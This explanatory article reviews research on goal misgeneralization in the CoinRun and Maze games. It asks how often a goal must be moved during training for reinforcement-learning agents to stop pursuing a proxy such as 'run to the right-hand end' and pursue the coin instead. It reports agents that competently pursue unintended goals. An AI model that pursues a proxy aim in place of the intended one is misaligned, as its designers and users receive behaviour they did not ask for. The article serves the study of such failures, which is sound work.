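# How many randomized goal placements prevent proxy goals in CoinRun and maze games

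## What are the games, and what goes wrong when the goal never moves?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an aim its designers did not intend. If the object that earns the reward in a simple video game is always in the same place during training, a program that learns by playing may learn to go to that place, and may keep going there after the object moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced this failure in two games, CoinRun and Maze. They also found that it became rarer when the object moved during training. In CoinRun, this was true even when the object moved in only 2% of levels (instances of the game, each with its own layout and object positions).

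### The two games and how agents learn them

CoinRun is a platform game seen from the side, like a much simpler Sonic the Hedgehog. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it at OpenAI for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), to measure how well a trained player handles levels it has never seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are deadly saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth. The level ends when the character dies, reaches the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500. Only the coin earns a reward, which is 10 in the version that Langosco and colleagues used. Reaching the right-hand wall earns nothing.

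*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes Maze and an updated CoinRun. In Maze, a mouse moves up, down, left or right to find a single piece of cheese, which is again the only reward. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The standard game places the cheese at random, so the researchers had to alter Maze to keep the goal in one place. CoinRun needed no such change because its coin was always at the end of the level.

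In both games, a program generates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. In CoinRun, the program varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates, the obstacles and the scenery. In Maze, it uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every square walled off and removes walls between squares that are not yet connected until the mouse can get from any square to any other. The resulting maze has no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. This procedural generation is meant to stop players from memorizing levels. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained a player on only 100 CoinRun levels, it solved 99% of those levels but 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the same kind of network solved about 98% of both.

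The player, or agent, is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, which means by trial, error and reward. At each step this policy network receives the current picture, 64 by 64 pixels in colour, and gives a probability to each of 15 possible actions. Its first moves are close to random. Langosco and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between recording the agent's play and adjusting the network. Each adjustment makes actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected, and less probable if they led to less. The expectation comes from a second output of the network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. To keep one lucky episode from changing the network too much, PPO removes the incentive to change an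 action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, typically 20%.

For their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues ran this cycle for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the original CoinRun, gives the average episode length as about 100 steps, which would mean that each level came up about twenty times. The agent is never told to fetch the coin and has only a reward that arrives at certain moments to guide it.

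### Goals, proxies and two kinds of failure

The intended goal is what the agent is rewarded for in training, here reaching the coin or the cheese. A proxy goal is a different aim that earns almost the same reward in training, such as going to the right-hand end of the level or to a particular corner of the maze. Both terms describe behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say that an agent can count as pursuing a goal without having any inner representation of it, let alone a desire for it, as long as its behaviour performs the corresponding task well.

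Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new levels where that goal no longer earns the intended reward. Suppose a new CoinRun level has its coin on a ledge halfway along. The agent plays well, jumping a saw, dodging an enemy and clearing a chasm, but it runs under the ledge to the right-hand wall and finishes with a reward of 0.

In a capability failure, another agent in the same level might mistime its jump and die in the chasm before reaching either the coin or the wall, or it might run into a crate and keep pushing until time runs out. Its reward is also 0, so a researcher has to look at what happened in the episode to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Langosco and colleagues did this for CoinRun by counting two outcomes: the agent dies or gets stuck, or the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. Shah and colleagues also require that the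 agent have the skills the intended goal demands in the new setting before they call a failure goal misgeneralization, since an agent that could not have reached the coin anyway has shown a lack of ability.

Both failures can happen even when the reward is correct. CoinRun's designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from the better-known problem of a badly written reward, where the agent scores highly by doing something nobody wanted. The agent that runs under the ledge scores badly on the same reward it was trained with.

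### What happened when the goal stayed put

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to the wall, and it learned to get there reliably. When they tested it with the coin at a random accessible spot, the agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, though it sometimes hit the coin by accident on the way. In Maze, they kept the cheese in the top right corner during training and moved it to random places afterwards, and the agent still went to the top right corner. Agents trained from different random starting networks behaved the same way, so one unlucky training run does not explain the result.

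Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's aim as "Go to the right-hand end", but the same episodes would also fit other aims, such as finding a tall wall. To test this, they made the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped at it or come back to it. The agent continued right, through the wall, in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The policy and the critic, which are parts of a single network, had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

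It may seem odd that 100,000 different levels could leave such a simple confusion in place. But consider what the reward looks like from the side of training. Take one agent that heads for the coin and another, equally skilled, that heads for the right-hand end, and write R(coin, i) and R(end, i) for the reward that each collects in training level i. Over N levels their average rewards are

(1/N) × [R(coin, 1) + … + R(coin, N)] and (1/N) × [R(end, 1) + … + R(end, N)].

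Because the coin lies at the end of every level, R(coin, i) equals R(end, i) for every i. The averages are therefore equal whether N is 100 or 100,000. PPO changes the network only in response to reward, and here both agents earn the same reward. Which behaviour the network learns therefore depends on which is easier for this kind of network to learn. Langosco and colleagues infer from the outcome that moving right was easier.

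Varied levels make the agent more skilled. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves and fail in any new layout, which is a capability failure. An agent trained on 100,000 layouts can handle saws and chasms wherever they appear. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a varied training environment as one of the conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training on 100,000 levels made the agent good at getting through new layouts, but it still ran past the coin. For it to learn to pursue the coin, the coin's position relative to the end would have had to vary across levels.

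### Two ways of moving the goal

Researchers have introduced that variation in two ways. One is to put the goal object at a random place anywhere in the level, but only in a small share of training levels, called the randomized fraction. With a fraction of 2%, about 980 of every 1,000 training levels have the coin at the end, and about 20 have it somewhere else.

The other way is to move the object in every level but only within a limited area, the spawn region. In Maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and trained agents with regions of size 1 to 16. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues set a starting point as a percentage of the level's length, drew the coin's horizontal position at random between that point and the right-hand end, and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. If the region is the last fifth of the level,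 the coin's position is random in every one of 1,000 levels but never falls in the first four fifths.

The two methods coincide at their extremes. Randomizing 0% of levels or limiting the goal to a single spot gives a goal that never moves, and randomizing 100% of levels or letting the region fill the level gives a goal that may be anywhere. Between these extremes, the first method gives the agent a few levels in which the proxy may lead far from the reward, while the second gives it many in which the proxy leads close to the reward but perhaps not quite onto it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained the second way, with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and ignored it for the corner in others, so an agent need not pursue only the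 reward or only the proxy.

### When a moved goal makes a difference

Moving the object helps only if pursuing the proxy goal then reduces the agent's reward on the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) sort levels into two classes based on the agent's return, which is the total reward it collects in an episode, with later reward counting for slightly less. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still get less than the best possible return on the intended goal, and non-distinguishing otherwise.

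In an example maze, the mouse starts in the bottom left square. One corridor runs up the left side and along the top to the top right corner. Another runs right from the mouse to a dead end a few steps away, where the cheese is. A mouse that heads straight for the top right corner follows the proxy goal and gets no reward, so this level is distinguishing, and training on it discourages going to the corner. If the cheese is instead halfway up the left-hand corridor, the mouse can't reach the corner without running into the cheese, because the maze has no loops. It gets the full reward whether it was heading for the cheese or the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing, even though the cheese is far from the corner.

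The same thing happens in CoinRun. An agent heading for the right-hand end can't miss a coin on the floor of a low passage, but it can easily miss one on a high ledge. It will collect a coin on open ground if it runs through that spot and miss it if it is in mid-jump. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition counts a level with a coin on open ground as distinguishing, because some agent that follows the proxy perfectly would miss the coin. A particular agent may still collect the coin every time and so get no correction from the level, which is why their full term includes the word "possibly".

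So a randomized level is not always a distinguishing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that levels of their own maze game with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing "in most cases". The randomized fraction can therefore overstate how many training levels are distinguishing. If the agent were bound to pass through half of all random goal positions, a randomized fraction of 2% would mean that only 1% of training levels were distinguishing.

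## How do researchers tell a coin-seeking agent from one that hits the coin by accident?

An agent that only runs right still collects many coins, because it has to cross the whole level and a randomly placed coin is often in its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens using a script that ignores the picture and picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent's success rate therefore includes coins it hit by accident, and researchers need a control to separate these from the coins it sought.

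### Counting the ways to fail

Researchers count capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, where it reaches the end without the coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) counted both failures on random-coin levels, so the two failure rates and the success rate add up to 100%. In the final version, Langosco and colleagues counted goal misgeneralization on random-coin levels but capability failures on training levels. Their capability failure rate therefore measures how well an agent plays the kind of level it trained on, and readers can't meaningfully add it to the goal misgeneralization rate or subtract one from the other.

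Both counts are necessary because an agent can have a lower rate of goal misgeneralization just by dying more often. Suppose one agent reaches the end without the coin in 40 of 100 levels. A second agent runs the same way but dies before reaching the end in 20 of those 40 levels. Its rate of goal misgeneralization is 20%, half that of the first agent, although it goes for the coin no more often.

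Some capability failures are easy to recognize, such as one that Langosco and colleagues illustrated in a conference presentation by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. Others are harder to classify. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the coin lies just in front of some monsters. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end stays on the left and never approaches, while another agent jumps straight to the coin. The first agent is usually counted as stuck, which makes this a capability failure. But it lacks only a way past the monsters, which it doesn't need because the level ends as soon as the agent touches the coin. Its failure looks more like goal misgeneralization under the definition of Shah and colleagues, which depends on whether the agent has the skills that the intended goal requires.

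Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal test, which compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of the path if something heading for a particular square produced it, averaged over the possible target squares. Let p_dev(τ) be its probability if a fixed rule produced it, one that looks only at the neighbouring square and picks a move, averaged over the possible rules. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path was goal-directed is

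p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)].

They applied this test to artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led to the goal scored 0.9999, as did paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position after it had moved. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route scored 0.0674. The test separates an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one that is wandering, but Langosco and colleagues consider it of limited practical use. It needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is generally hard to write down, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

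### Making the coin invisible

To find out how many of an agent's successes were accidents, researchers can compare its results when it can and cannot see the coin. The coin stays in the same place and gives the same reward in both cases, so any difference in results must come from seeing it. Counting failures does not show how many successes were accidental.

Langosco and colleagues computed this invisible-coin baseline and compared their agents with it. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end reached the end without the coin somewhat less often than the baseline. Seeing the coin may therefore have slightly attracted that agent, although the method of estimating the baseline could also explain some of the gap.

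Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the end of every level, then tested them on new levels, once with a visible coin and once with an invisible one. The average reward was nearly identical, so these agents were getting the coin about as often as they would have without seeing it. Shah and colleagues averaged over ten training runs and tested on 1,000 episodes, so one odd agent or a few lucky levels are unlikely to explain the result. They used a different learning algorithm from Langosco and colleagues, and a network with memory, so the two results would not contradict each other if one set of agents was weakly drawn to the coin and the other was not.

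### What a success rate of 59% means

Armstrong and colleagues used the go-right script as their baseline. They trained a standard agent much as Langosco and colleagues had, with the coin at the right-hand end, and tested it on 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them.

They compared it with an agent that used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from the British company Aligned AI. After the usual training, the ACE agent explored 50 random-coin levels without receiving any reward, moving mainly right, and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the correct function. Finally, the agent trained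 for another 100,000 steps on random-coin levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward instead of the real one. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the script | Gain as a share of the coins the script missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-right script | 55.50% | – | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
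| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The last column is (p − b) / (1 − b), where p is the agent's success rate and b is the baseline. It works like a correction for guessing in a multiple-choice exam. The script missed 44.50% of the coins, and the standard agent's lead of 3.63 points over the script is about 8% of that.

The baseline greatly affects how to interpret these rates. The ACE agent got about a fifth more coins than the standard agent, but its margin over the script was more than four times the standard agent's. The standard agent's 59.13% is very weak evidence that it was going after coins, because the script got 55.50%. It would be strong evidence if the script had got only 10%.

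Over 50,000 levels, chance would typically move a rate by only about 0.2 points, so the trained agent's 3.63-point lead over the script is real, at least for this one agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the lead likely comes from avoiding monsters and lava, which the script runs into. An agent that avoids them gets further and bumps into more coins, even if it ignores every one. They checked this explanation by watching the agents play. In one short level, both agents jump over the coin. The standard agent then jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turns back and gets the coin.

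If they are right, the script is too low a baseline for the ACE agent too. A fairer baseline would be the standard agent, which is roughly a skilled player that ignores the coin. Compared with the standard agent's 59.13%, the ACE agent's gain shrinks to 12.57 points, or 31% of the coins the standard agent missed. Some of that gain could still come from skill, since the ACE agent had extra practice on random-coin levels. Testing both agents with the coin invisible would have shown how much, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report such a test.

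These figures also cannot be compared with those in the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that their score for the standard agent differs considerably from the earlier one. A member of the 2022 team confirmed to them that the earlier paper used a different baseline, and called Armstrong and colleagues' scoring method reasonable. Armstrong and colleagues also count coins collected, so a death before the coin lowers the score, whereas Langosco and colleagues count arrivals at the end without the coin, which leaves deaths out. A success rate of 59.13% therefore does not imply a goal misgeneralization rate of 40.87%.

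The baseline is a script that chooses randomly among moves that go right. Kahn (2023), in the Fortune article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, described it as "an agent just performing random actions" and wrote that the earlier software did only about 4% better. Readers could easily conclude that the standard agent could hardly play, when it played fairly well but was heading for the wrong place.

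### What is the agent pursuing, if not the coin?

A success rate close to the baseline shows that an agent is not pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead. Langosco and colleagues partly answered this for the agent trained without randomization, using a permeable-wall test in which the agent passed through the wall in all 114 episodes. If the episodes are independent, that result would be unlikely for an agent that stopped at the wall more than about 3% of the time, so "move right" is the simplest remaining description of its behavior.

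Researchers in one study averaged the critic's estimates of future reward over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and found that the estimates barely responded to the coin. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimates. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the researchers note that the maps alone could not rule out some role for the coin.

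The critic's estimates don't directly show the agent's goal, because the critic doesn't choose the moves. The estimates peak just in front of the wall, so a researcher who had looked only at them would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

An agent's requests for help also give some evidence about what information affects its decisions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the far right ask for help from a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. The first agent was set to ask whenever it was unsure of its next move. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level.

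Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate controller to decide when to ask for help. When the controller received the game picture, it asked 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received the first agent's internal features instead, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. It seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often lay, rather than to the coins. They take this to suggest that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. A coin signal too faint for the controller to learn from would produce the same result, but in either case the agent probably made little use of information about the coin.

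### Offering a choice

A more recent approach is to put two possible goals in the same level and see which one the agent reaches. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in 8 by 8 mazes. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. They separately counted the episodes in which the agent reached neither object within 200 steps, so getting lost is not mistaken for a preference.

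Brown and Young also checked whether the choices hung together. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. No set of scores could have done this if the agents had been bumping into objects at random. A similar test in CoinRun would need levels where the coin and the right-hand end lie in opposite directions. The level where one agent turns back for the coin and the other stays at the wall is a single example.

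Choice tests can still mislead researchers about which feature an agent is responding to. In a maze experiment by Koch and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined similar choices, including one between a yellow gem and a red line, and some agents seemed to choose by shape. But when the agents chose between a green line and a red line, which differ only in colour, each agent's choice largely predicted its choice in the original test. The agents were detecting the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and which channel they used was arbitrary. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that reliably fetches coins may be responding to a feature that other objects could share.

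### Agents that trained with some randomization

The agents in the wall, critic and internal-feature tests had all trained with the coin in its usual place. No published study appears to have repeated these tests on CoinRun agents that saw a few randomly placed coins in training. Trinh and colleagues used an agent trained on random coins, but only as the helper, and did not examine it in the same way.

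The closest evidence comes from a maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which was trained with the cheese at varying positions within the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes, they examined the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The mouse has to choose there, so it can't pick up the cheese by accident on its way to the corner. Using three distances from each maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to get there.

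The researchers also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the high values followed the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the values in them with those from a different maze. Over 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is a baseline for how often the swap changes the move for reasons unrelated to the cheese's position. Setting a single number in one of the channels to a high value often drew the mouse towards the matching part of the maze.

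This network tracked the cheese's position and acted on it, but sometimes still went to the corner instead. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues examined seemed not to detect the coin at all. Moving the goal during training may explain the difference, but the two agents also played different games. For CoinRun agents trained with a small share of randomly placed coins, the evidence that they pursue the coin is still how often they miss it compared with the invisible-coin baseline.

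## What happened when 2% of CoinRun levels had a randomly placed coin?

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot in 2% of training levels, their agents ran past it to the end of the level much less often than agents trained with the coin always beside the wall. Randomizing the coin in a larger share of levels reduced this behavior further. The paper shows this result in a graph and gives almost no numbers, so it takes some work to establish how large the effect was and what the 2% refers to.

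### The training runs

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly.

The rest of the setup was standard for the paper's experiments. The agent trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, on the harder of Procgen's difficulty settings. Its network followed the IMPALA image-processing design, without the original's memory component. It chose each move from the current picture alone, so a coin that had scrolled out of view could no longer affect what it did.

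Although only 2% of levels had a moved coin, the agent would have met such levels throughout its training. In each round of PPO, the network learned from 16,384 steps of play and went over them three times before collecting new ones. At about 100 steps per episode, a round has some 160 episodes, and about three of these would have a moved coin. Only about 4% of the roughly 12,000 rounds in a full training run would have none (0.98^160 ≈ 0.04).

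Each run took about 30 hours on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics chip. At that rate, testing five fractions of randomized levels with ten runs each would take about 1,500 hours, so testing many closely spaced fractions would have required a lot of computing time.

### How far the failure rate fell

Langosco and colleagues' conference paper reports that goal generalization is "greatly improved" when 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, and that more randomization helps. A graph shows the rates of goal misgeneralization and capability failure, along with the invisible-coin baseline, for probabilities of a randomized coin from 0% to 20%. The text doesn't give any of these rates as numbers.

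The best available estimate of the improvement comes from a reader's comment on the forum LessWrong. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), posted there a year earlier by two members of the team, included a graph of the same two outcomes from the sweep. Adam Shimi judged from the graph that randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels had cut goal misgeneralization to about a third. This is one person's reading of a graph, but it fits the researchers' own description.

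If this rate fell by two thirds, that would also mean the agents ignored the coin about a third as often. As a made-up example, suppose an agent that always ignores the coin reaches the end without it in 45% of test levels, because in the rest it hits the coin by accident or dies. If the agent instead fetches the coin in two thirds of levels and ignores it in the other third, the rate drops to 15%. Accidental hits lower both figures in the same proportion, so they don't distort the comparison. This assumes that the levels where the agent still ignores the coin are typical. If most of them have the coin on a high ledge, where the agent rarely hits it by accident, the agent ignores fewer coins than the rate suggests.

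If Shimi's estimate is right, the failure rate must fall steeply at first and then flatten out, whatever the exact rates were at the larger fractions. The first 2 percentage points of randomization would have removed two thirds of the original failures, or a third per point. The next 18 points could remove at most the remaining third, or less than 2% of the original failures per point.

The researchers report no results between 0% and 2%, so the data don't show how the rate changes in that range. Most of the drop could have happened by 0.1%, or the rate could have fallen in a straight line all the way to 2%. A line joining the two points on a graph isn't evidence of a steady decline.

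### Why 2% is not a threshold

This experiment doesn't show that CoinRun agents need 2% of their levels randomized, because it didn't measure the minimum fraction required. To find that minimum, a researcher would first have to choose an acceptable failure rate, then test fractions above and below the point where agents reach it.

Whether 2% was enough depends on the target reduction in goal misgeneralization. On Shimi's reading, 2% was more than enough to cut misgeneralization by half, but it was too little to cut it by 90%.

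Langosco and colleagues' wording is consistent with this. They say that randomization improved goal generalization, but they don't claim that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels eliminated the failure. If it had, more randomization could not have helped further.

It is harder to judge how reliable the individual points in the sweep are, because neither the conference version of the paper nor the later version gives the number of training runs behind each one. In the conference version, the researchers say that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across ten random seeds, meaning ten training runs that began from different random numbers. In the later version, they say "multiple random seeds". Both statements are about the failure itself, such as the agent heading right when the coin has moved. The slides for Langosco and colleagues' conference talk do not include the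 sweep.

The number of runs matters because identical training can produce agents with different goals. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* reports training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and testing them over more than 10 million episodes. Agents that differed only in random seed sometimes developed different preferences, and some of the unusual ones appeared about once in 500 runs. Ten runs would have only a 2% chance of including an agent that rare (1 − 0.998^10 ≈ 0.02). So even if every point in the CoinRun sweep were an average of ten runs, it would be little help in determining whether an occasional agent trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels still ignores the coin altogether.

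An average can also hide how the failures are distributed. A failure rate one third as high could mean that every agent ignores the coin in a third of the levels where it used to, or that two thirds of the agents always go for the coin while the rest never do. The difference matters to someone who plans to train a single agent, and only results for each run would show which is true.

The overall trend is better supported than any one point. Larger fractions gave even better results, which we would have no particular reason to expect if the low rate at 2% came from one lucky run.

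### Did the agents fetch more coins or just die more often?

Shimi also noticed in the 2021 graph that capability failures became more frequent as randomization increased. This could be a problem for the main result, since extra deaths alone can lower the rate of goal misgeneralization.

In the 2021 post, both failure rates come from random-coin levels and add up to 100% with the success rate, so

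rise in success = fall in goal misgeneralization − rise in capability failure.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that goal misgeneralization fell from 45% to 15% while capability failures rose from 5% to 10%. The agents would then get the coin 25 percentage points more often, and extra deaths could account for at most 5 points of the 30-point drop in goal misgeneralization. Deaths could explain the whole drop only if capability failures had risen by as much.

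Shimi suggested that a few moved coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it has the skill to do anything more complicated. A less worrying possibility is that some of the rise in capability failures comes from agents that had begun to pursue the coin. Fetching a coin from an awkward place is harder than running past it, and an agent that gets stuck beneath a ledge while trying to reach the coin counts as one of these failures. Watching the episodes in which agents died or got stuck would help separate these explanations, but neither the post nor the paper reports such a check.

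The 2022 paper does not settle the matter either, because it counts capability failures on the training levels and so doesn't show how many agents died on the test levels before they could miss the coin. The published graph's legend also still contains "objective nonrobust", a term from the 2021 project, so the team may have relabelled the earlier graph. If they did, the two descriptions of how they counted capability failures would conflict.

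### Two per cent of what?

With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels with a moved coin. If the program gives each level an independent 2% chance of having its coin moved, the actual number will usually be within 100 of that.

Langosco and colleagues do not say whether a level keeps its coin in the same place each time the agent plays it. They write that 2% of training levels "have randomly placed coins", which suggests that the placement is fixed for each level. That would also fit how Procgen builds a level from its seed. But the axis label gives a probability, which could equally describe a new random draw at the start of each episode.

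The two designs would give the agent about the same number of episodes with a moved coin. At 100 steps each, 200 million steps make 2 million episodes, or about 20 per level, and 2% of these is 40,000. The difference lies in how those episodes are spread:

| | Coin placement fixed for each level | Coin placement drawn for each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a moved coin | about 40,000 | about 40,000 |
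| Levels that ever have a moved coin | about 2,000 | about 33,000 |
| Usual place of the coin in those levels | always the same random spot | at the end, with occasional exceptions |

The 33,000 figure comes from the chance that a level has a moved coin at least once in 20 plays, which is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

Whether a level keeps the same coin position or gets a new one each time it is played could affect what the agent learns. If positions are fixed, an agent could in principle memorize the exceptions, since each of the 2,000 layouts always has the coin in the same place. If positions are redrawn, the agent would meet the same layout with the coin in different places and could tell where the coin was only by seeing it. Redrawing therefore seems more likely to make an agent look for the coin. If Langosco and colleagues used fixed positions, their result is a little more impressive,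 because their agents could have earned the reward in training by memorizing levels instead of learning to pursue coins in general, but apparently did not rely on memorization.

Shimi also asked whether the randomized levels were spread through training or all came at the beginning or the end, but nobody in the thread answered. If they had all come at the end, the experiment would have measured how quickly a trained agent can be retrained. This is unlikely because the axis label suggests a constant probability, which would spread the randomized levels throughout training.

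Levels with a randomly placed coin can take up more than 2% of the agent's training steps, even if they make up only 2% of levels. An episode ends when the agent touches the coin, so an agent that misses it and reaches the wall stays there until time runs out at 1,000 steps. Suppose early in training an agent misses the coin this way in 40% of randomized levels, and all other episodes last 100 steps. The average randomized episode then lasts 460 steps, and randomized episodes take up almost 9% of all training steps. As the agent gets better at fetching the coin, these episodes become shorter and their share falls towards 2%.

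An agent that always runs right would still get the coin in many of the 2,000 randomized levels, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues' go-right script had a success rate of 55.50%. If the rate is similar in this version of the game, the agent would run past the coin and get no reward in fewer than 900 of these levels, or about 0.9% of the training set.

### The agents had practised on the test conditions

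In their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues used what they call a zero-shot protocol, in which the agent never sees the test environment during training. They make an explicit exception for this sweep, where the randomized training levels have coins placed the same way as in the test levels. An agent trained at 2% has therefore seen the test conditions thousands of times during training.

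The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn from rare examples. If the test layouts were new to them, it also shows that they can apply what they learned about moved coins to levels they haven't played. This is impressive because the coin was beside the wall in 98% of their training levels, so they could easily have treated the exceptions as noise.

This result is weaker evidence about coins in places unlike any the agent has met, because the coin could be in any accessible spot in the randomized levels, which left no new kind of position to test. A researcher could test this by keeping every moved coin on the ground during training and then putting the test coins on ledges. An agent that had learned to pursue coins should climb to get them, while one that had learned only to pick up coins along its route would run underneath.

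The training rewards distinguish the two goals when 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, but not when none do. The failures that remain at 2% are therefore a different problem from the failures at 0%. An agent that still runs past the coin at 2% has not fully learned from training that penalized this mistake.

### Later experiments in CoinRun

No published study appears to have repeated this sweep in CoinRun or tested a fraction between 0% and 2%. Later researchers have mostly used the game to study agents trained at the extremes. For example, Trinh and colleagues used one agent trained at 0% and a helper trained at 100%.

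Armstrong and colleagues' ACE agent outperformed their standard agent after 100,000 steps of extra training on random-coin levels, or 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million steps. This suggests that a trained CoinRun agent can change its behavior quickly when rewarded for getting the coin. But the extra steps all came at the end of training, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they were scattered through ordinary training, where the other 99.95% of steps would keep rewarding the agent for running right.

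The closest evidence for fractions below 2% comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who tested fractions as low as 0.001% in grid-world mazes. In CoinRun, the other published attempt to vary the coin's position during training is by Shah and colleagues, who changed the region where the coin could appear rather than the share of randomized levels.

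## How far must the coin or the cheese be allowed to move?

Two groups of researchers have trained agents with the goal object confined to part of the level and then tested them with the object anywhere. In CoinRun, letting the coin appear in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to fetch it wherever it was. In Maze, a mouse trained with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares still ignored much of the cheese it met elsewhere. In the largest mazes, which are 25 by 25 squares, that region also spans a fifth of the level in each direction, so the relative size of the region can't fully explain the difference in results.

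### The last fifth of a CoinRun level

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level in training and testing, in steps of 10% of the level's length. They tested agents from each training range on each test range. The results form a grid of average rewards, in which 10 would mean the agent got the coin in every episode.

The agents learned with V-MPO, which, like PPO, improves a network using its own recent play. The network had memory and trained on about 100 million different levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. From each of the ten training runs, the researchers kept the version that earned the most reward in periodic checks and tested it on levels outside the training set.

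Even mild variation in the coin's position during training was enough to stop agents from ignoring a moved coin. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level, which went on to collect coins placed anywhere. They don't present 20% as a minimum, so neither it nor the 2% in the earlier CoinRun sweep is a threshold.

Letting the coin move within the last fifth of the level affects most of the training levels. In steps of 10%, the coin can be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. If these positions are equally likely, the coin is away from the end in two thirds of levels. The table compares this with placing the coin at random in 2% of levels, assuming that a random coin is equally likely to be at any point along the level.

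| | Coin anywhere in 2% of levels | Coin in the last fifth of every level |
|---|---|---|
| Levels with the coin away from the end | 2% | 67% |
| Average distance of those coins from the end | about 50% of the level | 15% of the level |
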